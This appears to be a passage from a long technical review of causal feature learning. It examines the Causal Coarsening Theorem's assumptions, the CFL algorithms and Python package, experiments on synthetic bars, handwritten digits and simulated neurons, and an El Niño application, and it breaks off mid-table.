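Chalupka concedes that standard measure theory does not favour this assumption, and counting equations seems to weaken the case for it further. With two hidden states, a shared mechanism requires four separate equalities, two for the effects and two for the probabilities of the images, while a coincidence requires only one. If someone picked a distribution at random from those in which two images predict the same thing, the match would almost certainly be a coincidence.

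The defence is that distributions in nature do not arise at random. This argument is more convincing for large groups. In the bars example, 78 images have only a vertical bar, and all of them predict the same thing. A single shared mechanism explains the match, whereas if the images were unrelated, it would take 77 coincidences.

But two large groups of images with different effects can still have the same observed probability of T. Suppose we change two numbers in the bars example, so that P(T = 0) is .5 both for an image without a horizontal bar when H1 = 1 and for an image with one when H1 = 0. The observed P(T = 0) is then .5 for images with only a vertical bar and for images with only a horizontal bar, so all 156 of them fall into one observational group. After manipulation, however, P(T = 0) is .75 for the images without a horizontal bar and .25 for those with one. An experimenter who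 tested one image from this group would wrongly apply its result to the images of the other kind.

These numbers don't look contrived. They describe a world in which the hidden state and the horizontal bar matter equally, and a symmetry in the underlying mechanism could produce exactly that. This seems to be a serious problem for the assumption, because CFL also relies on mechanisms to explain why exact equalities would occur in nature.

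### Near-violations

A further difficulty is that no finite sample can establish that two probabilities are exactly equal. Researchers have to group images whose estimated probabilities are close, so near-violations of the theorem matter as much as exact ones. Unlike exact violations, near-violations have positive measure.

In the example with the two images, the effects differ by ten percentage points whatever the value of g. The predictions are equal only when g is 1/4 or 1/2, but they differ by less than two percentage points for every g between about .16 and .64, nearly half of the possible range.

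At g = .6, for instance, the prediction is .44 for image 1 and about .43 for image 2, while the effects are .44 and .34. A researcher would need about 24,000 observations of each image to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in predictions at the 5% significance level. About 370 experimental trials with each image would give the same chance of detecting the difference in effects. In this case, experimenting on both images would be much easier than relying on observation to tell them apart.

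The invented pair of images shows that knowing violations have "measure zero" is little reassurance when you have a few thousand data points, but it cannot show how often real systems come this close to a violation.

Kinney and Watson raise a more basic doubt about the term, pointing out that the result matters only if Lebesgue measure correctly describes how likely different distributions are. A set of Lebesgue measure zero also has zero probability under any smooth spread of probability over the possible distributions, so their objection applies only when probability concentrates on exact values. This might happen in a system that evolution or an engineer has tuned to keep something constant. A thermostat, for example, is designed so that heating cancels heat loss.

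CFL's own premise is another example. Under Lebesgue measure, the existence of any macro-variable has probability zero, so anyone who uses CFL has already rejected that measure as a description of the world. Yet they rely on the same measure to dismiss coincidences. These positions are compatible if one believes that mechanisms create some exact equalities and that everything else varies freely, but that is a belief about the system under study and cannot be derived from the mathematics.

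### Checking the groups

Experiments can test the assumption. If all the images in a group have the same effect, a second image should give the same result as the first. Chalupka and colleagues recommend testing at least one image from each group, and testing several seems wise when resources allow. In the altered bars example, half the images in the mixed group have one effect and half have the other, so five randomly chosen images would include both kinds about 94% of the time.

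Smaller impurities are harder to find. If one image in ten has a different effect from the rest, testing 22 random images gives a 90% chance of including one of them, and each image needs enough trials to reveal the difference.

Rare exceptions to a macro-variable's usual effect may go unnoticed. Chalupka discusses a room whose temperature switches on the air conditioning. The sensor actually responds to the particles near it, and their speeds could change a great deal while the room's average stayed the same. Some states of the room therefore have the "wrong" effect for their temperature, but they are so improbable that no one would ever come across them. Chalupka accepts that CFL cannot distinguish a macro-variable with a few such exceptions from one with none, because nobody can test every low-level state. This hardly matters for most purposes, but someone who sets the low-level state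 deliberately could pick one of the exceptions.

### Other assumptions

Eberhardt lists three conditions for the theorem: the variables are discrete, there is no causal feedback, and a "technical assumption" holds about the nature of the confounding. The framework also requires that the cause comes before the effect and does not depict it.

The theorem assumes there is no feedback, which limits where it can be applied. In the Pacific, winds change the sea surface temperature, which in turn changes the winds. Chalupka says that this system "definitely experiences feedback (over time)", and that it is not known whether the theorem still holds when there is feedback. The El Niño study therefore applies CFL outside the conditions under which the theorem has been proved.

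The proof also relies on discreteness. It adds up the exceptions for all pairs of images, which works because there are finitely many pairs. With infinitely many states, exceptions that each have measure zero can add up to a set that does not have measure zero. For example, a line has no area, but infinitely many parallel lines can fill a square. Chalupka expects that extending the theorem to continuous macro-variables will be difficult, although defining such variables is easy.

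### Continuous outcomes

Huang and colleagues extend the theorem to continuous outcomes by using their division of outcomes into intervals, or bins. Two states are in the same observational class if each bin has the same probability whichever state is observed, and in the same causal class if each bin has the same probability whichever state is set by intervention.

The proof is then almost the same as before. For two states with different effects to give equal predictions, they would have to satisfy a polynomial equation for every bin. With the causal and confounding partitions fixed, the exceptions again have measure zero.

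Huang and colleagues present this as a theorem about continuous variables in general, but they bin only the effect. Their proof uses the probability of each exact value of the cause in each hidden state, which is always zero for a continuous quantity such as temperature. The proof therefore doesn't settle the case Chalupka thought difficult, where the cause is continuous.

The paper's informal summary also states the theorem backwards. In the introduction, Huang and colleagues write that the observational partition "can be refined into" the causal one, and a later passage again describes the causal partition as refining the observational one. Refining a partition means splitting its cells, whereas the formal theorem and its proof are about merging them. If the causal partition were a refinement, images in the same observational cell could have different effects, and one experiment per cell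 would not be enough.

The choice of bins can also change the results. Huang and colleagues tested this on data from an American job-training programme, using the change in participants' income as the outcome. When they asked for two groups of people, binning made little difference. When they asked for four, the method without bins found a group consisting only of people who had not received the training. With bins, this group appeared in only two of the 13 settings, at 218 and 435 bins. They conclude that more bins make the group more likely to appear, though it was absent at 262, 305, 348 and 392. Some of this variation comes from randomness in the algorithm, so the theorem's guarantee about the true partitions gives little indication of how stable the estimated ones will be.

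### Could observation replace experiments entirely?

In climate science, even one experiment per group may be impossible. Chalupka proposes a method for such cases that tries to infer from a table of joint probabilities whether one variable causes another, a hidden variable influences both, or some combination of the two.

In general, the same table can arise in any of these ways, so no method can always be right. But some explanations may be much more likely than others. Chalupka generated random tables from six possible causal structures, assuming that causes and mechanisms are independent of each other and that all probability distributions are equally likely. A neural network then learned to guess the structure from the table. It was wrong about a quarter of the time when the variables had two values. With ten values, it made 85 errors in 10,000 cases, and about 201 when the test tables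 came from less uniform distributions.

To apply this to CFL, one would try every way of merging the observational groups of the cause and of the effect, run the network on each pair of candidate variables, and choose the coarsest pair that it labels as cause and effect. There are 15 ways to merge four groups and 115,975 ways to merge ten, so the search soon becomes impractical. The network is also most accurate on variables with many values, for which the search is slowest.

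The premise that all distributions are equally likely raises a deeper problem. A network trained on random tables learns what causation looks like in distributions that almost never have exact macro-variables, but it would then have to find such variables in distributions that supposedly have them. Confounding could also mislead the network, because the true cause C can be confounded with the effect, as in the example of the all-black and all-white images. Chalupka presented the method as a conjecture and had not tested it on CFL's partitions.

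## How are the high-level variables learned?

The Causal Coarsening Theorem applies to groups of images that predict the same behaviour, but raw data are not grouped this way. Most photographs occur only once, each followed by a single outcome, so P(T | I = i) has to be estimated with a model that generalises across similar images rather than by counting. Chalupka and colleagues have published three algorithms that turn such estimates into macro-variables. One requires the researcher to specify the behaviour in advance, while the other two construct both the cause and the effect from raw data.

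### Learning the cause of a known behaviour

The algorithm in Chalupka and colleagues' first paper takes in a set of images and an estimate of P(T | I = i) for each one. Images with the same estimate form an observational class. There are four steps:

1. Pick one image from each class.
2. Measure its effect by experiment. If T is a neuron firing above a certain rate, this could mean showing the image many times in a laboratory and counting how often the neuron does so.
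3. Give every other image in the class the same value.
4. Train a neural network to predict these values from the pixels.

The trained network takes any image, including one from outside the original set, and returns an estimate of P(T | man(I = i)).

In the bars example, an ordinary network would learn four different observed probabilities of T = 0. The causal labels have only two values, .83 for images without a horizontal bar and .17 for images with one. Vertical bars don't affect these labels, so the network doesn't need to use them. But it might still use them if nearly all the training images with a horizontal bar also had a vertical one, because it would then be right most of the time. Chalupka and colleagues therefore add altered images to the training set and test their effects. They do this as part of training the manipulator function, which finds the closest image with a chosen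 effect.

### Learning causes and effects together

When the effect is also raw data, there is no behaviour to label. The algorithm in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* takes pairs (i, j), where i is an image the experimenter chose to show and j is the neural recording that followed. It returns a function that assigns a value of C to any image and another that assigns a value of E to any recording.

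1. Estimate the density P(j | man(i)), meaning how concentrated the probability is around recording j after image i, for every combination of an image and a recording in the data.
2. Arrange the estimates in a table with a row for each image and a column for each recording. Cluster the rows, then cluster the columns.
3. Count how often each cluster of images occurs with each cluster of recordings. This gives a much smaller table of probabilities.
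4. Merge clusters of images that have similar rows in the small table, and clusters of recordings that have similar columns.
5. Train one classifier to assign new images to the final groups and another to assign new recordings.

Chalupka and colleagues tried this on their simulation of 100 neurons, with 10,000 images divided equally among the four kinds. The large table has 100 million entries, but the experiment produced only 10,000 pairs. The other entries are estimated from similar images and recordings, so many will be inaccurate. The algorithm can safely start with too many clusters because the small table averages over many pairs, which should smooth out the errors and show which clusters belong together. The final table was very close to the true one, though Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that they could design such a balanced set of images only because they already knew the answer.

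Merging the columns is harder than merging the rows. Suppose a group of recordings has probability .8 after an image, and the clustering splits it into one quarter and three quarters. The two columns then contain .2 and .6, even though the recordings in them are equally likely. Rescaling every column to sum to one would remove this difference, but it would also merge some recordings that are not equally common, which E, by definition, keeps separate.

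### Regression in place of density estimation

Density estimation becomes very difficult when the data have many dimensions. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, avoid it by predicting only the average effect. Their algorithm takes in pairs (x, y), such as a wind map and a sea temperature map from the same week, and returns a group for every x and every y:

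1. Train a model to predict y from x with the smallest possible squared error. The ideal prediction is the mean of y given x.
2. Cluster the predictions. All the x's with predictions in the same cluster form a cause group.
3. For each y, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the y's that occurred with each cause group. A short distance indicates a high density.
4. Cluster the y's by these distances to get the effect groups.

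The third step needs only one number per cause group. In the El Niño study, it described each temperature map with four numbers, whereas the earlier algorithm would have needed a density for each of 13,140 wind maps.

A small invented example shows how the steps fit together. A researcher shows four images twice each and counts a neuron's spikes:

| Image | Spike counts | Mean | Cause group |
|---|---|---|---|
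| 1 | 0, 21 | 10.5 | A |
| 2 | 1, 20 | 10.5 | A |
| 3 | 10, 31 | 20.5 | B |
| 4 | 11, 30 | 20.5 | B |

Clustering the means gives groups A and B. With k = 1, the algorithm then finds the distance from each count to the nearest other count in each group. For a count of 0, the nearest is 1 in group A, at a distance of 1, and 10 in group B, at a distance of 10. All four counts from group A are at a distance of 1 from their own group and 9 or 10 from the other, and the reverse is true for group B. The algorithm therefore finds two effect groups, {0, 1, 20, 21} and {10, 11, 30, 31}. The first contains both very low and fairly high counts because both are equally likely after images 1 and 2 and neither occurs after images 3 and 4.

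### Equal means, different effects

A fifth image that produces counts of 10 and 11 would have a mean of 10.5, so it would join images 1 and 2 in group A. The resulting table would give an image from group A a one-in-three chance of producing a count of 10 or 11, but images 1 and 2 never produce those counts and image 5 always does. The algorithm would have created an ambiguous manipulation, which CFL is supposed to prevent.

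Chalupka and colleagues recognise that distributions with equal means can differ, but argue that this is less of a risk in practice than failing to learn a high-dimensional density. Their argument seems reasonable for the climate data, where the method would confuse two wind maps only if they predicted the same mean temperature at each of 495 points. It is less convincing for neural recordings. If a rhythm starts at a different moment on each trial, its peaks and troughs can cancel out in the average, leaving almost the same flat line as no rhythm.

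The problem disappears when the effect is a yes or a no, because the mean is then the probability of a yes and determines the whole distribution. In other cases, a researcher can predict more than the mean. Predicting the square of the spike count would be enough here, since the square averages about 210 for images 1 and 2 and about 110 for image 5. As a more general solution, Chalupka and colleagues suggest training a network to describe the distribution of y for each x as a mixture of bell curves, then clustering the mixtures.

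### Why not just cluster the data?

Both algorithms use ordinary clustering routines, but they apply them to estimated probabilities or predictions rather than to the raw data. Chalupka and colleagues illustrate the difference with two independent variables, x and y, each equally likely to fall anywhere between .2 and .4 or between .6 and .8. On a scatter plot, the data form four clumps, and any reasonable clustering algorithm would find all four, or two along each axis.

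CFL finds one state for each variable. Knowing x doesn't help predict y, so a well-trained regression model predicts .5 for every x, and all the x's form a single cause group. The y's fall into two equally dense clumps, so they have similar distances to their neighbours and form a single effect group.

In the simulation, half of the neurons fire rhythmically about half the time, whatever the image. Clustering the recordings directly would split every true effect group in two according to this irrelevant rhythm. Plain clustering also did worse than CFL at identifying El Niño in the climate data.

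Independence doesn't always reduce the effect to one state, however. If y were twice as likely to fall in the upper clump, the two clumps would have different densities, and CFL would separate them even though x has no influence on either. Something similar happened when Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the climate data in time, which destroyed any relation between wind and temperature. They asked for four groups of each. The table gives the probability of each temperature group after each wind group:

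| Temperature group | Wind group 1 | Wind group 2 | Wind group 3 | Wind group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 26% | 24% |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The columns for the four wind groups are almost identical, so the groups amount to one cause state. But Chalupka and colleagues count three or four effect states among the temperature groups, depending on whether 25% and 27% are close enough to merge. Evidence that the supposed cause does anything would therefore be a difference between the cause groups in what follows them, not the presence of several effect groups.

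### Running the algorithms on observational data

The simulated neuroscience data came from an experiment, so the groups were causal. Given observational data, the same two algorithms estimate P(y | x) instead of P(y | man(x)) and return an observational partition. Each boundary between groups is then a hypothesis that crossing it would change the effect, which only an experiment or other causal evidence can confirm.

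In the El Niño paper, Chalupka and colleagues go too far when they write that two wind maps in the same cell are "guaranteed to have the same effect" on the temperature macro-variable. The theorem allows exceptions, and its proof does not cover feedback like that between winds and sea temperatures. The cells also come from an algorithm that compares only means, so it can put images as different as 1 and 5 in the same group.

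### Choices left to the user

Chalupka and colleagues call their choice of four states for the climate variables "rather arbitrary". A user can't rely on the algorithm to correct a bad choice. On the shuffled data, it returned four wind groups because the researchers had asked for four. Comparing the probabilities in the final table reveals groups that should be merged, but to find groups that should be split, the user has to run the algorithm again with more states. Kinney and Watson instead decide how coarse the variables should be based on the purposes of whoever will use them.

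The results also depend on the clustering method. According to *Some Notes on Clustering*, in the CFL software documentation, k-means is easy to tune because its only setting is the number of clusters, but it finds only round clusters. DBSCAN, which joins points in dense regions, finds clusters of any shape and determines how many there are, but it is harder to tune and may fail to separate overlapping clusters.

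Neither method works well if there are no real groups. If a behaviour becomes steadily more likely as an image gets brighter, k-means would cut the range of brightness into as many pieces as the user requested, while DBSCAN would probably join it all into one group. Both results would look like macro-variables, but images within a group would have different effects.

The density-based algorithm also assumes smoothness, meaning that similar images have similar effects and that similar recordings are about equally likely. It needs this assumption to estimate the likelihood of the millions of image and recording combinations that never occurred. In the original bars example, though, a horizontal bar is a complete row of black pixels. Erasing one of those pixels barely changes the image but removes the bar and changes the effect. A model that assumes smoothness tends to blur this boundary unless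 the training data include many images close to it.

Whether two points count as similar depends on how the user measures distance. If y consists of temperature and rainfall, recording rainfall in millimetres instead of centimetres makes every difference in rainfall ten times larger. Rainfall could then dominate both the clustering and the search for neighbours. In very high-dimensional data, the distances between all pairs of points become nearly equal, so the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other point.

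### The cfl package

*Welcome to CFL* (Kahn, Wahle and colleagues, 2022) presents cfl, a free Python package that implements a version of the regression algorithm and builds on Chalupka's original code. The source code is public, but the licence permits only non-commercial use.

The package runs three components in order: a conditional density estimator, a clusterer for causes and a clusterer for effects. Despite its name, the density estimator currently calculates only the mean of y for each x, according to CFL's *Some Notes on Conditional Density Estimators (CDEs)*, so the package would also put images 1 and 5 together. The default estimator is a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units. For continuous effects, the package then averages the distances to the k nearest neighbours in each cause group, whereas the 2016 algorithm used only the distance to the k-th. For categorical effects,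 it estimates the probabilities of the categories themselves.

Both clusterers use DBSCAN by default, but the CFL documentation warns users not to rely on this without considering their own data. To help users choose settings, the package can try a range of them and plot how accurately the resulting groups reproduce the clustered values. The user then looks for the "elbow", the point after which extra groups bring little improvement, and types in a setting. The code includes a function for finding the elbow automatically, but the developers say it doesn't work well, and the package doesn't use it.

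The CFL tutorial applies this to 5,000 images from the bars example, each 10 pixels by 10. It tries between two and ten cause groups, and the improvement levels off at four, the correct number of observational groups. This is an easy case, with a yes-or-no effect. The plot is also limited more generally because, for causes, it measures how well the groups reproduce the network's predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the groups can fit them perfectly and still be wrong.

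After the groups are in place, the package can suggest which samples to use in experiments. According to the CFL documentation, a function selects samples from the densest part of each group, up to 100 per group by default, and discards any close to a boundary. These samples are good for measuring a group's typical effect but poor for checking whether everything in the group has that effect, because mistakes are most likely near the boundaries. A researcher who wants to check this should add some samples from near the boundaries or choose some at random.

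Another function compares two groups one micro-variable at a time to show which measurements distinguish them. This should work well if the groups differ in a single measurement, such as the temperature at one location. It is less helpful for the bars, because a horizontal bar can be in any of ten rows, so each pixel is only slightly more likely to be black.

Kahn, Wahle and colleagues still update the package occasionally. The first release was in June 2021 and version 1.3.2 came out on 1 April 2025, according to *cfl vulnerabilities*, a page by the security company Snyk. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now lists version 1.3.3.

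## What have the experiments with images shown?

A network trained on causal labels estimates the probability that an image will produce the behaviour, such as .17 for an image without a horizontal bar, but this number doesn't show which part of the image is responsible. Chalupka and colleagues therefore trained a second function that edits images to change their effect. They tried it on synthetic bars and on handwritten digits. A third experiment, with simulated neurons, tested whether CFL could find a cause and an effect together.

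### The manipulator function

The manipulator function takes an image i and a causal class k, and returns the image in class k that is closest to i:

M(i, k) = arg min d(i, j), over all images j with C(j) = k

Here d is a distance between images, and "arg min" means the image j that minimizes that distance. Comparing the original image with the edited one should then show what makes the causal difference.

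Chalupka writes that in the bars example, a perfect manipulator would remove a horizontal bar by erasing a single pixel and would leave any vertical bar intact. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the vertical bar stays intact. A horizontal and a vertical bar always cross, and erasing the pixel where they cross removes both. This edit is as small as erasing any other pixel in the row, and when several images are equally close to the original, any of them satisfies the definition. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulator includes no check on whether the spurious correlate has changed. They choose the closest image as a heuristic for keeping it unchanged.

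Their experiments measure the distance between two images by squaring the difference at each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. This measure is a poor guide to what people see, although the first paper describes the resulting edits as "perceptually optimal". Moving a bar down by one row in an otherwise white image of ten pixels by ten changes 20 pixels, yet the image looks much the same and has the same effect. Erasing one pixel of the bar is a far smaller change by this measure, but it removes the cause. Chalupka and colleagues call the choice of distance crucial and list alternatives, such as comparing the features a network has learned, but they don't test them.

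### Training a manipulator

Nobody knows the true boundaries of the causal classes in advance, so the search has to rely on a network's estimate of them. The training procedure alternates between searching and experimenting:

1. Train a network on images with known causal labels.
2. Pick some of these images at random and choose a new causal class for each.
3. For each image i with target label c, search for the image j that minimises (1 − α) · |C(j) − c| + α · d(i, j), where C(j) is the network's output for j.
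4. Show the new images to the real system and measure their effects.
5. Add the new images and their measured effects to the data, and start again.

The number α sets the balance between reaching the target and staying close to the original. Suppose the network labels an image 0, the target is 1, and the nearest image labeled 1 is at a distance of 4. With α = .1, the penalty is .9 for keeping the image and .4 for changing it, so the search changes it. With α = .5, the penalty is .5 for keeping it and 2 for changing it, so the search returns the original.

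Chalupka and colleagues track the manipulation error, which is the average gap between the target label and the measured label, and the manipulation distance, which is the average distance between the original and edited images.

The fourth step makes the procedure work. The search returns the smallest edit that changes the network's output, and exploiting a mistake in the network often takes a smaller edit than changing the cause. Each round therefore collects new data where the network is wrong. The step also requires many more experiments than the Causal Coarsening Theorem suggests. The theorem requires one per observational group, or four for the bars, while the manipulator needs one for every edited image in every round.

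### Synthetic bars

The first experiment, GRATING, uses a simplified bars model in which each image has at most one bar of each kind and random noise fills only about 3% of the pixels. Chalupka and colleagues used the theorem to assign causal labels, then trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units.

At the first iteration, almost 40% of the edits failed to change the effect, compared with 6% by the twentieth. (A caption in the first paper mentions ten iterations, but the thesis plots all twenty.) The average distance hardly changed, while the edits disturbed far fewer irrelevant pixels, so the later manipulator was making changes of about the same size but in the right place.

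The network failed early on even though it had already learned from causal labels, probably because the original images contain almost no borderline cases. They have so little noise that a row is either completely black or nearly white, so the network gets no evidence about a row with one pixel missing until the edited images supply it.

Chalupka and colleagues also emphasise that the trained manipulator ignores the vertical bar, although it correlates strongly with the behaviour. This test was easier than it sounds, because the two coins in the model are independent. Vertical bars therefore don't correlate with the causal labels, and using them would not have helped the network predict those labels, even before the first edit. They did not report a harder test in which the two kinds of bar usually appear together.

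### Handwritten digits

The second experiment uses human judgements instead of simulated behaviour. Its images come from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The behaviour T is whether a person says that an image contains a particular digit, such as a 7. The manipulator's task is to turn other digits into 7s, and 7s into something else, while changing the images as little as possible.

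Chalupka and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the ten digits. Each network learned from 5,000 images, half showing its digit and half showing others, and then edited 1,000 of them to reverse their label. The researchers mixed the 10,000 edited images and posted them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Annotators saw 25 images at a time and typed the digit in each one, or a question mark if they couldn't guess. Each round used 200 annotators, and five people judged every image, for a total of 50,000 judgements. The majority answer became the image's new label, and the networks trained again on the enlarged data.

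Over about five rounds, the manipulation error fell, but this time the distance grew. With the first network, the closest 0 to a given 9 was a slightly altered 9 that people didn't accept as a 0. Later manipulators removed whole strokes of the old digit and added strokes of the new one. Chalupka and colleagues show randomly selected digits, not just the best results.

The MNIST experiment is the group's most realistic experiment with images, but it doesn't test the main claims of CFL. People labeled each MNIST image by looking at it, so Chalupka and colleagues treat the relation between image and label as causal from the start. This left no confounding to remove and no observational partition to coarsen. The researchers also chose the ten digit categories themselves, so CFL did not discover them. CFL produced a network and a set of edited images, but no description of what makes a 7 look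 like a 7.

Turning a 7 into something else is also easier than turning another digit into a 7. An image that annotators mark with a question mark counts as "not a 7", so a manipulator can succeed by making a 7 illegible, whereas an edited 9 must be recognisable as a 7. The manipulation error averages over both kinds of edit.

Taking the majority answer can also conflict with CFL's definition of the causal partition, which separates images that produce the behaviour with different probabilities. Chalupka and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone agrees about each image. But if three people in five see a 7 in one image and all five see it in another, the majority rule gives both images the same label, even though the probability of the behaviour may be about .6 for one and 1 for the other.

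### Simulated neurons

In the bars and digits experiments, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. The simulation of 100 neurons tests the harder case in which the effect is also raw data. Chalupka and colleagues generated the activity with equations designed to reproduce the behaviour of human cortical neurons, and averaged it over ten-millisecond windows. They then shuffled the order of the neurons, because a real experimenter wouldn't know which ones belong together. After shuffling, a person can hardly tell the recordings apart by eye.

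The algorithm compressed the images and recordings with neural networks before estimating probabilities, and it initially found more clusters than there are true groups. Some clusters mixed members of different groups. One, for example, consisted mostly of recordings with only the 30 Hz rhythm but included some with both the rhythm and the pulse. After merging clusters, the algorithm found the four correct groups of images and the four correct groups of recordings, with little mixing between groups. It also ignored the irrelevant rhythm in the other half of the neurons.

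That last result depends on the choice to have the rhythm occur in half of the recordings, which makes recordings with and without it equally common after any given image. If the rhythm occurred in four out of five recordings, the two kinds would belong to separate groups under CFL's definition of the effect.

The researchers also knew the right answer when they judged the clusters, which they wouldn't in a real experiment. They merged clusters with an automatic threshold, but recommend that users merge them by hand.

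Chalupka explains that most of the group's experiments are simulations "by necessity". To know whether CFL has found the true cause, researchers must either build the system themselves or test it thoroughly, which is expensive. This is a good reason to start with simulations, but success in them mainly shows that the algorithms can recover a simple structure that someone built into them.

### Adversarial examples

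An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although people see no important difference. The first digit manipulators produced similar images, because their edits changed the network's answer but not the annotators'. In their first paper, Chalupka and colleagues suggested that training a manipulator could be seen as an attempt to make a classifier robust against such examples, although their main purpose was to extract causal features.

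Researchers have since developed a related method called adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. In CFL's procedure, people report what the altered images look like. Adversarial training instead assumes that a small enough change leaves the category the same, and trains the network to keep giving the original answer.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether such networks can guide changes that people do notice. They used standard and adversarially trained networks to alter photographs of animals in nine categories, such as dogs, frogs and crabs, either to remove the original category or to produce a chosen one. They limited the size of each change, measured pixel by pixel as in CFL's experiments. People on Mechanical Turk then saw each image for a fifth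 of a second and picked one of the nine categories.

Image changes designed with a standard network had almost no effect on people. When the changes were designed with an adversarially trained network and their size was limited to 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same limit, had no effect.

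A limit of 30 is large for this field. Gaziv and colleagues note that studies of adversarial attacks typically use changes of up to 3. But 30 is still less than a quarter of the median distance between two natural images, which they put at about 130.

These results support the connection that Chalupka and colleagues saw, because a search guided by an adversarially trained network does roughly what a manipulator function should do, on natural photographs rather than small images of digits. The results also suggest that much of the improvement is possible without asking people about every altered image, which would save a lot of money. But the categories still came from human labels, and the networks did not have to separate causes from confounded features.

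The networks also match people only partly. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as the networks' answers. Networks trained on changes of up to 1 agreed with people less than those trained on changes of up to 3, but raising the limit to 10 made the edits less effective at changing people's answers.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated images that produce the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as a natural image does. When the images were matched at a late stage, people often couldn't recognise them. Targeted changes to the networks made the images more recognisable but did not remove this mismatch between networks and people.

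This matters for CFL because a causal class should contain only images with the same effect, however different they look. The search in manipulator training penalises distance, so it checks images close to those already in the data and would probably miss a distant, meaningless pattern that the network places in the same class as a 7.

### Natural images and brain recordings

There is little published evidence that anyone has used CFL itself on natural photographs or brain recordings. Chalupka wrote in 2017 that compelling applications to science or industry were still missing. Caltech's software documentation (2022) lists two worked applications, to the synthetic bars and to El Niño, and Kahn and colleagues also credit a contributor with an example using MNIST. Caltech's project page, *Causal Feature Learning*, says only that CFL "could" derive candidate variables such as personality from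 neural data.

The closest later work, *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling* (Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), studies a worm. It uses the Causal Coarsening Theorem as part of a method for deriving cognitive states from neural activity, with the activity as the cause and behaviour as the effect. The method predicts the probability of each behaviour from the activity and clusters the predictions, much as CFL does. It also tests whether the current group is enough to predict the next one without knowing the earlier groups. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues rely on the theorem to limit any later experiments to about one per group.

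Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues applied the method to recordings from five *C. elegans* worms, which have only 302 neurons. Each recording covered 107 to 131 of these neurons and lasted 18 minutes. Nobody stimulated the neurons, so the researchers claim only that their groups are consistent with observed behaviour, not that the groups have the same causal effect on it.

A more basic problem with treating these groups as causes of behaviour is that the behaviour was not observed directly. The worms were immobilised, so the researchers who made the recordings inferred each behaviour from the activity of particular neurons whose role they already knew. The supposed effect was therefore partly a function of the supposed cause, which CFL's assumptions rule out for the same reason that x cannot cause 2x. A proper test would require recordings from freely moving worms while experimenters stimulate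 many different neurons, and Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues report that no such data were publicly available.

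## What has it found in climate and social data?

Chalupka and colleagues built most of their test systems themselves, so they knew what the algorithm should find. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) was their first attempt to construct both a cause and an effect from real measurements. They hoped to find El Niño, and they could still check the result because climate scientists already have an official definition of it.

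### El Niño and its definition

In a normal year, winds from the east push warm surface water across the Pacific towards Indonesia, and cold water rises off South America to replace it. During El Niño these winds weaken, less cold water rises, and the eastern Pacific warms. During La Niña the winds are stronger and the water is colder. Chalupka writes that events occur three to seven years apart. The current El Niño is record-breaking, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026).

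The official threshold for El Niño is half a degree above normal in Niño 3.4, a stretch of the equatorial Pacific. A three-month average more than 0.5°C below normal there counts as La Niña. "Normal" used to mean a 30-year average, but tropical sea temperatures were changing too quickly for such an average to keep up. In February 2026 the US Climate Prediction Center switched to an index that compares Niño 3.4 with the tropics as a whole, and kept the half-degree threshold (*CPC adopts Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)*, 2026). In its historical record, the center marks an event only if the index stays past the threshold for at least five overlapping three-month periods in a row.

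So the definition is partly a convention, and forecasters can revise it. Chalupka and colleagues used it only to check their results.

### Four wind states and four temperature states

The climate study used maps of surface wind and sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. There are 13,140 maps of each kind, one for each day except leap days, and each shows the average over a week. The wind maps record only the west-to-east component. The maps come from a reanalysis, a data set that US agencies produce by fitting a climate model to the available observations. The model also fills in places and times that nobody measured, so some of the relation between wind and temperature in these maps may come from its equations.

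The regression algorithm predicted each temperature map from the wind map for the same week. Chalupka and colleagues asked for four groups of each and named them afterwards, by looking at how the average map in each group differed from the overall average. A "westerly" week may therefore be one in which the usual easterly winds were merely weak. The table gives the probability of each temperature state in weeks with a given wind state:

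| Wind state | Cold American coast | El Niño | La Niña | Warm American coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The El Niño state occurred only in weeks with the westerly state, which fits the standard account that easterly winds weaken during El Niño. Even in those weeks, a warm coast without El Niño was three times as common as El Niño. The four rows are clearly different, so CFL's rule gives no reason to merge any of the wind states.

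Kinney and Watson ran CFL on the same data before trying their own utility-based version, and they also found a westerly pattern that goes with El Niño. The other wind states look less stable. Easterly winds south of the equator go with slightly warmer water in their results, but with a cold coast three times out of four in the original table.

To see what distinguishes the temperature states, Chalupka and colleagues matched each map in one state with the most similar map in another and averaged the differences. This procedure is a manipulator function restricted to observed maps. Low temperatures in the Niño 3.4 region were the main mark of La Niña. Changing a cold-coast map to an El Niño map required a tongue of warm water reaching west into that region, while changing it to a warm-coast map did not.

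### How closely the states match El Niño

Chalupka and colleagues then compared their states with the half-degree threshold, applied to single weeks instead of three-month averages. They called a week a mild El Niño if Niño 3.4 was more than 0.5°C warmer than usual for the time of year, and a strong one if it was more than 1.5°C warmer. For La Niña they used the same thresholds below the average. The precision of a state is the share of its weeks that pass a threshold:

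| Temperature state | Pass the mild threshold | Pass the strong threshold |
|---|---|---|
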